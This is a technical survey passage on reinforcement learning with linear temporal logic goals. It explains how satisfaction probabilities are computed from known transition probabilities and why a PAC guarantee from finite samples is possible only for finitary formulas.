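# Probabilistic guarantees for reinforcement learning with linear temporal logic goals, and what must be known of the transition probabilities

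## What is being guaranteed: goals in temporal logic and the probability of meeting them

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trying actions in an environment and observing what follows. Its designer usually states the goal as a reward, a number the agent receives at each step and whose total it tries to maximize. The designer can instead state the goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), as a formula about the whole course of events, such as "visit both rooms again and again and never fall into the trap". Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. RL researchers adopted it because it is hard to write a reward that is highest when the agent behaves as they want.

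A sequence of events either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. Most environments are partly random, so the agent can rarely ensure that the formula is satisfied, and the natural measure of its behaviour is the probability of satisfying it. A guarantee in this field is a statement about that probability.

### The environment and the policy

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a start state s0 and a transition function P, where P(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and for each state and action they sum to 1. The transition graph has an arrow for each transition with probability above zero, but omits the probabilities themselves.

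For example, a robot in a hallway might have two actions. "Wait" leaves it where it is. "Cross" takes it to the goal room with probability 0.9 and drops it into a trap with probability 0.1, and it can't leave either place afterwards. The transition graph of this MDP has an arrow from the hallway to the goal and another to the trap, and it would be the same if the probability of falling into the trap were 0.001.

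A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a policy with memory may depend on the whole history so far. Either kind may be deterministic or may choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. Memory brings no advantage for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, but it often does for LTL goals, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*.

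In a second example, a robot in a hallway must at some time fetch a key and at some time pass through a door that locks behind it for good. A deterministic memoryless policy makes the same choice every time the robot is in the hallway, so the robot never does both. A memoryless policy that chooses the key with probability q, and the door otherwise, succeeds only if its first choice is the key. For q < 1, its success probability is therefore q, which can be arbitrarily close to 1. At q = 1 the robot never goes to the door, and the success probability drops to 0. With one bit of memory, recording whether it has the key, the robot can succeed with probability 1. In practice, an automaton provides this memory by reading the run and tracking progress on the formula.

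### Formulas about infinite runs

A labelling function connects the states to the formula. It assigns to each state the atomic propositions that hold there, simple facts such as "goal" or "trap". A run of the MDP is an infinite sequence of states and actions, so it produces an infinite sequence of labels, and an LTL formula is true or false of that sequence. Formulas combine atomic propositions with "not", "and" and "or", and with four temporal operators:

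- X ("next"): "X goal" means that the robot is at the goal one step from now.
- F ("eventually"): "F goal" means that the robot is at the goal now or at some later step, with no deadline.
- G ("always"): "G not trap" means that the robot is never in the trap.
- U ("until"): "(not door) U key" means that the robot gets the key at some step and does not pass the door before then.

Only the operators X and U need to be defined directly. Let w be the sequence of labels and w[i:] its suffix from position i onwards. Then w satisfies X φ if w[1:] satisfies φ. It satisfies φ U ψ if, for some j ≥ 0, w[j:] satisfies ψ and w[k:] satisfies φ for every k < j. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates "not F not φ".

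Much of the logic's usefulness comes from nesting its operators. "GF a" means that a happens infinitely often, because at every point of the run a still lies ahead. If a and b stand for being in each of two rooms, "GF a and GF b" is the goal of returning to both rooms forever. "FG a" means that from some point on a always holds. Yang and colleagues restate three classic control exercises this way: keeping a pole balanced on a cart is "G up", driving an underpowered car out of a valley is "F goal", and swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is "FG up".

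*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer example. A robot in an office building must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. As a formula, this is "GF office1 and GF office2 and G (busy implies not conference) and F break". In the sample run, the robot leaves the storage room, reaches the first office at step 6 and the second at step 16, then keeps alternating between them, visiting the break room at some point. The formula sets no deadline for the break room visit, so the robot could postpone it for a million steps and still satisfy the formula, but would violate it by never going.

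### The satisfaction probability

Once the policy is fixed, only chance decides which run occurs, and every LTL formula has a definite probability of coming out true. For a policy π and a formula φ this is the satisfaction probability:

V(π) = Pr(a run under π satisfies φ).

The optimal value V_opt is the supremum of V(π) over all policies, including those with memory. A policy π is optimal if V(π) = V_opt, and ε-optimal if V(π) ≥ V_opt − ε.

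The optimal value may be well below 1. In the hallway with the trap, the best policy for "F goal" crosses and satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. For "G not trap" alone, the best policy waits forever and satisfies the formula with probability 1. A guarantee of near-optimality is therefore relative to the best probability achievable in the environment, so a policy within 0.05 of the optimum for "F goal" may fail in 15 runs out of 100.

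Unlike a discounted reward, the satisfaction probability does not depend on how quickly the robot reaches the goal. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99, a robot that reaches the goal at step 100 receives about 0.37 of the reward it would have received by reaching it immediately. Both runs satisfy "F goal", so both count fully toward the satisfaction probability.

### Formulas that finite observation can settle

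An agent sees only finite stretches of a run. Whether a finite stretch can be enough to determine if a formula holds depends on the formula's place in a hierarchy that Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli drew up in 1987. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H labels are always enough to determine whether it holds. For example, "a and X a" is finitary with H = 2. "Reach the goal within 50 steps" and "a holds for 100 steps" are also finitary, although Yang and colleagues note that the latter takes a conjunction of 100 terms to write in plain LTL. All other formulas have an infinite horizon.

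| Formula | Class | Can a finite stretch prove it true? | Can a finite stretch prove it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and X a | finitary | yes | yes |
| F goal | guarantee | yes, on reaching the goal | no |
| G not trap | safety | no | yes, on entering the trap |
| GF a | recurrence | no | no |
| FG a | persistence | no | no |

The class name "guarantee" is unrelated to guarantees about learned policies. The finitary formulas are exactly those in both the guarantee class and the safety class. The higher classes contain combinations, such as "F a and G b" (obligation) and "GF a and FG b" (reactivity).

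The table covers what can be proved from the labels alone. A robot that has entered a room without exits will never reach a goal outside, but we need to know the transition graph to conclude this.

Over an infinite horizon, even a very small transition probability can also change the probability of meeting a goal from 1 to 0. Suppose that a robot slips into the trap with probability 0.001 at every step. It stays out for 100 steps with probability about 0.90, but it stays out forever, as "G not trap" requires, with probability 0. For a robot that never slips, both probabilities are 1.

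### What "guaranteed" may mean

The strongest guarantee is an exact value. In the hallway, it would be that this policy reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and no policy does better. Anyone who accepts the model then knows how often the robot will fail before it has moved.

A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") is about a policy learned from a finite number of samples. The user picks a tolerance ε and a risk δ, the algorithm draws N sampled transitions and returns a policy π, and the guarantee is

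Pr(V(π) ≥ V_opt − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

This line contains two probabilities. V(π) is the probability that a run of the finished policy meets the goal, while the outer probability is over the training data, which may happen to be unrepresentative. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee means that if a hundred teams repeated the training independently, on average at most one would get a policy whose V(π) is more than 0.05 below the best possible.

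Yang and colleagues also require efficiency, meaning that in every MDP, N may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, let N also depend on a measure of how quickly a run settles into the behaviour it repeats forever. If N depends on a quantity that nobody knows, the user cannot calculate when to stop sampling, even if the formula for N is correct.

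An asymptotic guarantee drops the finite N and requires only that, with probability 1, the values V(πn) of the algorithm's successive policies π1, π2, π3, ... converge to V_opt as n grows. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) and *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) define it this way. Enough training would bring the policy's value arbitrarily close to V_opt, but the policy may still be useless after a million samples.

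The word "guarantee" often refers to convergence in the limit. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) use it this way in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* when they write that their algorithm "is guaranteed to converge". The "optimality guarantees" in the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also concern convergence, and they depend on "the appropriate hyperparameters", the settings that a user chooses before training.

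One can also keep the finite number of samples and give up the choice of ε. The algorithm runs for as long as the user allows and then reports a confidence interval, for example that with 99 percent confidence the best achievable probability lies between 0.2 and 0.95. Yang and colleagues call this a best-effort guarantee and include in this category the method from *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019). The guarantee holds even if the interval runs from 0 to 1, but the user then learns nothing, since every probability lies in that range.

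### What the algorithm may know beforehand

RL papers commonly assume that the learner knows the states, the actions and the start state but not the transition function, and that it can sample from the environment. Around this default, algorithms for LTL goals differ a good deal in what they require:

- All transition probabilities. An MDP with 1,000 states and 4 actions has up to 4 million of them.
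- The transition graph, which shows what can happen after each action but not how often.
- A lower bound p_min on the smallest non-zero transition probability. This is a single number. If it is 0.01, then whatever can happen at all after an action happens at least once in a hundred tries on average.
- A generative model, a simulator that the learner can start in any state with any action. It returns one sampled next state and never displays the probability behind it.
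- Runs from the start state only. The learner can act, observe and reset, so to try an action in a remote state it must first get there.

These assumptions cannot all be ranked on one scale, because the graph and p_min are facts about the MDP, while a generative model is a means of collecting data. An algorithm may need one of each. Ashok and colleagues treat two settings, one with only a bound on the minimum transition probability and one with the graph. Papers also sometimes describe the same algorithm by different assumptions. Perez and colleagues list a method that Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu published in 2014 as needing the graph, while Yang and colleagues list its guarantee as depending on the time the MDP takes to reach a steady state. The method requires more than either description alone suggests.

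Some kinds of knowledge fall between those on the list. In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent must know which transitions are possible and which of them are sufficiently likely. For example, a designer might know that a robot's move ends in the intended cell with probability at least 0.7, but not know the exact probability. A Bayesian learner, as in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition functions, and updates it with each observation. "Optimal" then means optimal on average under that belief.

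### The claim to be tested

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) note that algorithms that compute policies directly from a model take the transition probabilities as given, and that some learning methods offer PAC guarantees only when the user knows certain properties of those probabilities. At the time they knew of no RL algorithm that maximised the satisfaction probability of LTL formulas in general with a PAC or convergence guarantee. It would be easy to conclude from this that probabilistic guarantees for LTL goals require full knowledge of the transition probabilities.

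Nobody disputes this for exact values in general. The 0.9 in the hallway is a transition probability, so no one can state it exactly without knowing it. The dispute is over the weaker guarantees, and over the word "full". *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) makes a more careful version of the claim, that some prior knowledge of the transition probabilities is indispensable if the constraint must hold with the desired probability from the first episode of learning. That knowledge may be far less than the whole table. Chang and Bansal (October 2026) say the PAC guarantees available for restricted classes of problems depend on an unobservable quantity of the MDP, such as the smallest transition probability, which is one number compared with the up to 4 million that full knowledge would require.

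"Require" is ambiguous too. Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the satisfaction probability "without learning the transition probabilities", meaning that their algorithm doesn't store them. The user may still need to know something about those probabilities to choose the algorithm's settings or to say how much training is enough.

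## Computing the guarantee when the transition probabilities are known

A designer who knows every transition probability can calculate the optimal satisfaction probability, and a policy that attains it, without any samples. Researchers in probabilistic model checking have refined this calculation since the 1980s. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard algorithm for LTL. It combines the MDP with an automaton for the formula, finds the parts of the combined model where a robot can go on satisfying the formula forever, and computes the highest probability of reaching one of them.

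### An example with two rooms

A robot starts outside two rooms, a and b. Its only action there, "enter", leads to room a with probability 0.9 and to a trap with probability 0.1. The robot cannot leave the trap. In either room it can choose "slow" or "fast". "Slow" moves it to the other room with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it where it is. "Fast" moves it to the other room with probability 1 − p and into the trap with probability p = 0.001. The formula is "GF a and GF b", which requires the robot to visit both rooms infinitely often.

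Over a short stretch "fast" looks like the better action. It changes rooms almost every time, while "slow" needs two steps on average.

### From the formula to an automaton

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the run's labels one at a time and may change state after each. A Büchi automaton has some accepting transitions, and it accepts an infinite sequence of labels if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The example needs only two states, "need a" and "need b". The automaton starts in "need a" and moves to "need b" when it reads a. When it then reads b, it takes the accepting transition back to "need a". All other labels leave its state unchanged. The automaton therefore takes the accepting transition infinitely often exactly when the run visits both rooms infinitely often.

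This automaton is deterministic, meaning that each state and label allow only one next state. Some LTL formulas, such as "FG a", have no deterministic Büchi automaton. If one existed for "FG a", it would accept the sequence in which a always holds, so it would take a marked transition after finitely many a's. If one label without a came next, followed only by a's, the sequence would still satisfy "FG a", so the automaton would have to take another marked transition after finitely many more a's. Repeating this forever produces a sequence in which a fails infinitely often but marked transitions still recur, so the automaton would wrongly accept it.

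Nondeterministic Büchi automata, which may offer several next states for the same label, can express every LTL formula. Such an automaton accepts a sequence if some sequence of choices takes marked transitions infinitely often, but the right choice may depend on future labels, which a policy cannot see. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's, but only by guessing each letter correctly before it arrives. If a fair coin produces the letters, the probability of guessing n in a row correctly is 2^−n, so the combined model gives a satisfaction probability of 0 when the true probability is 1.

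One remedy is to keep the automaton deterministic and make its acceptance condition richer. A deterministic Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (E, F) of state sets. It accepts if, for at least one pair, it visits E only finitely often and F infinitely often. Two states are enough for "FG a", since the automaton only needs to record whether a held in the last label. E contains the state for when a failed, and F contains the state for when a held.

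The other remedy is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which makes no further choices once it has taken an accepting transition. For "FG a", its first part is a single state that loops on every label. At any step it may jump to a second state, which has an accepting loop for labels with a and goes to a dead end on any other label. After the jump, the run is accepted only if a holds from then on. The policy decides when to jump and can see the state of the MDP, so it can wait until the robot is somewhere it can keep a true forever. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this limited nondeterminism makes Büchi automata as expressive as deterministic Rabin automata. The Büchi condition is also simpler than the Rabin condition and easier to turn into rewards, which matters for learning without a model.

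Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the combined model equals the best probability that the run satisfies the formula. Deterministic automata always have this property, and so do the limit-deterministic automata that the usual constructions produce. Hahn and colleagues also construct "slim" automata, which have at most two possible next states at each step and are good for MDPs without being limit-deterministic.

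The size of the automaton used to be the main obstacle in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues recall that, about a decade before their report, the methods in the model checker PRISM turned one fairness requirement into an automaton with 4 states. The conjunction of two such requirements gave more than ten thousand states, and the translation for three had not finished after a week. Newer translators, such as Rabinizer, Spot and the library Owl, avoid the step that caused this growth and now scale about as well as translators to nondeterministic automata. However, *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) cites a double-exponential lower bound on the translation to limit-deterministic automata, so some formulas will produce an enormous automaton with any translator.

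### The product MDP

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state s and an automaton state q. When action a takes the environment from s to s', the automaton reads the label of s' and moves from q to q'. The probability of the step is still P(s' | s, a), because a deterministic automaton adds no randomness. If the automaton is nondeterministic, its choices become additional actions of the product.

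In the example the product has 4 × 2 = 8 states, of which the robot can reach five.

| Product state | Action | Next product state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| (start, need a) | enter | (a, need b) 0.9; (trap, need a) 0.1 |
| (a, need b) | slow | (b, need a) 0.5, accepting; (a, need b) 0.5 |
| (a, need b) | fast | (b, need a) 0.999, accepting; (trap, need b) 0.001 |
| (b, need a) | slow | (a, need b) 0.5; (b, need a) 0.5 |
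| (b, need a) | fast | (a, need b) 0.999; (trap, need a) 0.001 |

Both trap states lead only to themselves. The original formula was about infinite sequences of labels, but in the product the goal is to take accepting transitions infinitely often. The current product state contains all the history a policy needs to pursue that goal.

### Accepting end components

An end component is a non-empty set of states together with a set of actions available in them. None of these actions can lead out of the set of states, and the robot can get from any state in the set to any other using only these actions. A maximal end component is one that is not contained in a larger end component.

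If the robot takes an action infinitely often, then with probability 1 every possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often, however unlikely. So under any policy, the states and actions that recur forever form an end component with probability 1. Conversely, a robot inside an end component can make every state and transition in it recur forever with probability 1, for instance by choosing at random among the component's actions.

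For a Büchi automaton, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. The robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1 once it is inside an accepting end component, and a run that never settles in one satisfies the formula with probability 0. The optimal satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. For a Rabin pair (E, F), the algorithm deletes the states in E and then searches the remaining states for end components that contain a state in F.

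In the example, (a, need b) and (b, need a) form an end component with "slow" as its only action. When p is above 0, "fast" can lead to the trap, so it cannot belong to the component. The component contains the accepting transition from room a to room b, so it is accepting. Each trap state is also an end component, but neither contains an accepting transition.

### The equations for reachability

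Let W be the union of the accepting end components, and let Z be the set of states from which no path leads to W. The highest probabilities x(s) of reaching W satisfy the Bellman equations:

x(s) = 1 for s in W,

x(s) = 0 for s in Z,

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · x(s') for every other state s.

The last line means that a state's value is the value of its best action, and an action's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of the states it may lead to. In the example, the start is the only state outside both W and Z, and it has one action. Its value is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9, so V_opt = 0.9.

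Larger models need an algorithm, such as linear programming, policy iteration or value iteration. Linear programming minimises the sum of all x(s) while keeping each x(s) at least as large as the value of every action in s. Policy iteration computes the values of one policy, switches to better actions wherever it finds any, and repeats until it finds none. Value iteration starts with x = 1 on W and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly applies the last equation to all remaining states. After k rounds, x(s) is the highest probability of reaching W within k steps. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) reports that tools mostly use value iteration because it handles large models best.

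### When value iteration may stop

Value iteration computes values that rise towards the true ones but may never reach them, so a program has to stop at some point. For a long time, tools stopped when a round changed no value by more than the desired precision, but this rule is unsafe. Suppose a robot pushes at a jammed door. Each push takes it to the goal with probability 0.0000001 and into a trap with the same probability, and otherwise changes nothing. The true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. The first round raises the computed value from 0 to 0.0000001. This change is smaller than a precision of 0.000001, so the program stops and reports 0.0000001.

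Established tools have made similar errors. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) built a small MDP whose true maximum is 0.75 and ran PRISM and Storm, another widely used model checker, on it with a requested precision of 10^−6. Both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the requested precision. At 10^−8 the answer improved to 0.7497, but the user could not tell from either number how far off it was.

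Bounded value iteration, also known as interval iteration, adds a second sequence that approaches the true values from above. The lower bound L starts at 1 on W and 0 elsewhere, and the upper bound U starts at 0 on Z and 1 elsewhere. The program updates both with the same equation, so L(s) ≤ x(s) ≤ U(s) holds after every round. It stops once the bounds differ by less than 2ε, when their midpoint is within ε of the true value. At the jammed door, the bounds after one round are 0.0000001 and 0.9999999, and the program needs about 66 million rounds to stop with ε = 10^−6. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, both tools gave a correct answer with bounded value iteration after about 300,000 rounds.

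Several later methods compute the two bounds faster. Quatmann and Katoen compute the probability of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability of still being undecided after k steps. They use these to bound what can happen after that. They measured an average speed-up of about 20 percent. The algorithm in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) guesses a value between the bounds for one state and uses further updates to determine whether the true value is above or below it. Each successful guess at least halves the interval for that state.

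### Why end components must be collapsed

The upper bound can get stuck, as the earlier hallway with the actions "wait" and "cross" shows. For "F goal", its equation takes the larger of x, the value of waiting, and 0.9, the value of crossing:

x = max(x, 0.9).

Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves the equation. The true value is the smallest solution, 0.9, as it is in every MDP with a reachability goal. Linear programming finds this value because it minimises, and value iteration from below approaches it. The upper bound starts at 1 and stays there, because max(1, 0.9) = 1.

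The hallway and the action "wait" form an end component. The equation sets the value of waiting to the value of the hallway itself, and does not account for the fact that a robot that waits forever never arrives. According to *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025), the equations of a maximising MDP have solutions other than the true values if and only if end components remain. An end component can contain more than one state. In an example from *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023), two states lead to each other, and each keeps an upper bound of 1 because the other's is 1.

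Collapsing each maximal end component outside W and Z into a single state, which keeps only the actions that can lead out of the component, solves this problem. This changes no maximum probability, because inside the component the robot can reach any exit it chooses with probability 1. In the hallway, only "cross" remains, the equation becomes x = 0.9, and the upper bound drops to 0.9 in one round. Once all such components are collapsed, every policy reaches W or Z with probability 1, so the equations have exactly one solution and both bounds converge to it. Learning algorithms that have only estimated probabilities use the same two bounds and must also handle end components.

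### Reading off the policy

Outside W the policy takes an action that attains the maximum in the equation. If several actions tie, the program has to pick one that makes progress towards W. In the hallway, for example, "wait" and "cross" both have the value 0.9, but a robot that always waits reaches the goal with probability 0. In a collapsed model the program selects the best exit and sends the robot there. Inside W the policy stays within the accepting end component and keeps heading for its accepting transitions.

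The result is a memoryless policy on the product, which corresponds to a policy with memory in the original MDP. The robot keeps track of the automaton state q, updates it with each label it sees, and looks up its action for the current pair (s, q). For the robot that had to fetch a key before going through the door, the automaton state records whether it has fetched the key. The two-room example doesn't need this memory, because the best action is "slow" in both rooms.

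Under this policy, the robot enters room a with probability 0.9. The probability that it is still in the same room after n slow steps is 2^−n, so with probability 1 it keeps changing rooms forever. The policy therefore satisfies the goal with probability exactly 0.9.

A robot that always chooses "fast" eventually falls into the trap with probability 1, like the slipping robot in the previous section, so its satisfaction probability is 0. The same is true for every p above 0, even 10^−12. At p = 0 the satisfaction probability is 0.9, so it is discontinuous there.

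Using "fast" a limited number of times lowers the value less. A robot that makes k fast moves and then stays with "slow" has the value 0.9 · (1 − p)^k, which is about 0.81 for k = 100. The optimal value doesn't jump, because "slow" is available for every p. If we removed "slow", "always fast" would be the only policy, and the optimal value would jump from 0.9 to 0.

### What needs the numbers and what needs only the graph

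Most of this procedure does not use the values of the transition probabilities. The automaton depends only on the formula, and the end components and the set Z depend on which transitions are possible. As Palasamudram and colleagues point out, the set of states from which the formula can be met with probability 1 depends only on the transition graph, and graph algorithms find it in less than quadratic time. Only the last step uses the probability values, to compute the highest probability of reaching this set, which is the optimal satisfaction probability.

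In the two-room example, the exact optimum depends only on the first step's success probability, 0.9. If "slow" changed rooms with probability 0.01 instead of 0.5, the robot would take far longer between visits, but V_opt would still be 0.9. If "enter" succeeded with probability 0.8, V_opt would be 0.8. This qualifies the claim that an exact value requires full knowledge of the transition probabilities. A designer who knows the graph does not need the probabilities inside the region where success is certain or the region where it is impossible. If the robot can satisfy a formula with probability 1 from the start, the graph alone gives the exact optimum, 1, and an optimal policy.

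Between these regions the transition probabilities may matter a great deal. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game in which the players try to collect all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. A six-sided die decides what happens in each round, and the players choose only when it shows a basket. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. If each face can instead have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the graph stays the same, but the best achievable winning probability can range from 0.4315 to 0.7961.

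The graph must show exactly which transitions have nonzero probability. Rounding p = 0.001 down to 0 changes the probability by only a thousandth, but it deletes an arrow. The rounded model then permits "fast" inside the accepting end component, so "always fast" and "always slow" both have a computed value of 0.9, and the program may return either. If it returns "always fast", the robot's actual satisfaction probability is 0.

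### Cost and current tools

For an MDP with |S| states and an automaton with |Q| states, the product has at most |S| · |Q| states. As Perez and colleagues note, finding an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the product for Büchi and Rabin conditions. The total running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the MDP but, because of the automaton, doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) gives the problem's complexity as 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid this growth for all formulas. The polynomial bound comes from linear programming. Each round of value iteration goes through the transitions only once, but the number of rounds can depend heavily on the probabilities, as in the jammed door example.

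On realistic models of moderate size the calculation is fast. The board game has 22,469 states, and Volk and colleagues solve it in Storm with three methods:

| Method | Computed probability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| value iteration | 0.63135730 | 0.015 s |
| policy iteration | 0.63135731 | 0.24 s |
| optimistic value iteration | 0.63135767 | 0.018 s |

The third method comes from *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019). It runs ordinary value iteration from below, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and then tests whether the guess is valid. In this model, it guarantees a bound on the error and takes almost no extra time.

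Storm and PRISM both accept LTL formulas for MDPs. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, PRISM typically works with deterministic Rabin automata or a generalised form of them, and Storm obtains deterministic automata from Spot. PRISM users can also plug in an external translator through a standard file format for automata. EPMC starts from a nondeterministic automaton and tries constructions that take less computation before building a fully deterministic one. MultiGain 2.0, an extension of PRISM, combines LTL goals with long-run average rewards.

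These programs can return wrong results. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list as causes ordinary bugs, algorithms whose developers did not know they were unsound, rounding errors, and faults in external software such as commercial solvers. They therefore extended Storm to produce a certificate with its answer, and wrote a separate certificate checker that they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

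To check claimed upper bounds, the checker applies the Bellman equation once to every state. If no value rises, the Knaster-Tarski theorem implies that the claimed values are at or above the equation's smallest solution, and hence at or above the true values. For lower bounds, checking that no value falls is not enough. In the hallway, a claimed lower bound of 1 would pass that test, because waiting preserves the value 1. The certificate must therefore also give a finite distance to the goal for every state with a positive claimed value, counted only along actions that support that value. "Wait" supports the value 1 but brings the robot no closer to the goal, and "cross" supports only 0.9, so no finite distance exists and the checker rejects the claim. The checker accepts a claimed lower bound of 0.9, because "cross" supports that value and leads to the goal in one step.

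## Why finite data alone cannot give the guarantee

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities must rely on samples, and any finite set of samples may miss a rare transition. Yang and colleagues proved that this rules out a PAC guarantee for most LTL formulas. They showed that an algorithm can give such a guarantee in every MDP if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H labels always determine whether it holds. An agent can therefore learn "reach the goal within 50 steps" with a PAC guarantee, but not "F goal", "G not trap" or the two-room formula "GF a and GF b".

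The theorem is about algorithms with no prior knowledge of the transition function. They have to choose the number of samples N using only ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

### Two environments that look the same

The proof for "F goal" uses two MDPs, M1 and M2. In both, a robot stands in a hallway with two buttons and pushes one at every step. In M1 the left button takes it to the goal with probability p, and the right button takes it into a trap with probability p. In M2 the two buttons are swapped. A push otherwise has no effect, and the robot can never leave the goal or the trap. The best policy always pushes left in M1 and right in M2, and it reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is.

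No policy is good in both MDPs. The robot leaves the hallway at some time with probability 1, and the push that takes it out leads to the goal in one MDP and to the trap in the other. For every policy π, the two satisfaction probabilities therefore add up to 1:

V_M1(π) + V_M2(π) = 1.

A policy that picks a button at random at every step has value 0.5 in both MDPs. Memory doesn't help, because the robot only finds out what a button does when it leaves the hallway, and then it is too late to choose the other one. If ε is below 0.5, no policy is ε-optimal in both.

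During training, the learner can tell M1 from M2 as soon as it sees a push lead out of the hallway. The probability that N samples include such a push is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For N = 1,000, this bound is about 0.63 if p = 0.001 and about 0.001 if p = 0.000001.

If no push in the data leads out of the hallway, the data are equally likely in M1 and M2. Whatever policy the algorithm then returns, in at least one of the two MDPs it fails to be ε-optimal with probability at least 1/2. The total probability of failure in that MDP is at least (1/2)(1 − p)^N. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, so

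N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.01, the bound gives these numbers:

| p | Smallest N that the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 390 |
| 0.001 | 3,911 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.9 million |

For any δ below 1/2, the bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, so every N is too small for some p. Letting N grow exponentially or faster with the size of the MDP does not help, because the hallway has the same few states for every p.

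A generative model doesn't help either, because only pushes in the hallway are informative, and the bound holds even if the learner uses all N samples on them.

### Extending the argument to every infinite-horizon formula

Yang and colleagues extend the proof by looking for sequences of labels where no finite beginning determines whether the formula holds. Suppose a sequence satisfies the formula and consists of a finite stretch u followed by a finite stretch v repeated forever. They call it uncommittable if there are finite stretches x and y such that, after any number of repetitions of v, continuing with x and then repeating y forever violates the formula. For "G not trap", v is a step outside the trap and x is a step inside it, so the robot can still violate the formula at the next step however long it has been safe.

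A sequence that violates the formula can also be uncommittable, if some continuation x can still satisfy the formula after any number of repetitions of v. For "F goal", v is a step outside the goal and x is a step at the goal.

Such a sequence provides the labels for a new pair of MDPs. While the robot waits in the hallway, it produces u once and then v repeatedly. Beyond one exit, v keeps repeating, and beyond the other, the labels are x followed by y repeated forever. Taking one exit satisfies the formula and taking the other violates it, so the learner again has to find out where each button leads. For "GF a", for example, a holds in the hallway and in the room beyond one exit, but not in the room beyond the other. A policy satisfies "GF a" exactly as often as it reaches the first room, so the lower bound on N also holds here.

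Every formula outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable sequence that satisfies it. The proof uses a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. If there were no such sequence, the automaton could never get from an accepting cycle to a rejecting one. The formula would then be certain to hold once the automaton entered an accepting cycle, after finitely many steps, so it would be in the guarantee class. By the same reasoning, every formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable sequence that violates it. Only the finitary formulas are in both classes, so every other formula has an uncommittable sequence.

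For finitary formulas a PAC algorithm exists. Yang and colleagues combine the MDP with an automaton that reaches a decision within H steps, and give a reward of 1 for entering its accepting state. An algorithm that Christoph Dann and others published in 2019 then learns a near-optimal policy from a number of samples of the order

(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

ignoring further logarithmic factors. Here |S| is the number of states of the product, which may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But no transition probability appears in the bound.

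The hallway shows why none is needed. When the task is "reach the goal within 50 steps" and p = 0.000001, even the right button succeeds with a probability of only about 0.00005. Pushing the wrong button lowers the probability of success by at most that much, so every policy is within 0.05 of the optimum. A transition rare enough to be missing from a large sample is also unlikely to occur within 50 steps.

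### An independent proof for safety

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* independently proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas. Its example can be described as a robot that may stay in a hallway or move permanently into a side room. In the first MDP, M1, the hallway is safe, but the side room's floor gives way with probability d at each step. In M2, the side room is safe, but the hallway floor may give way. In a third MDP, M0, neither floor ever gives way.

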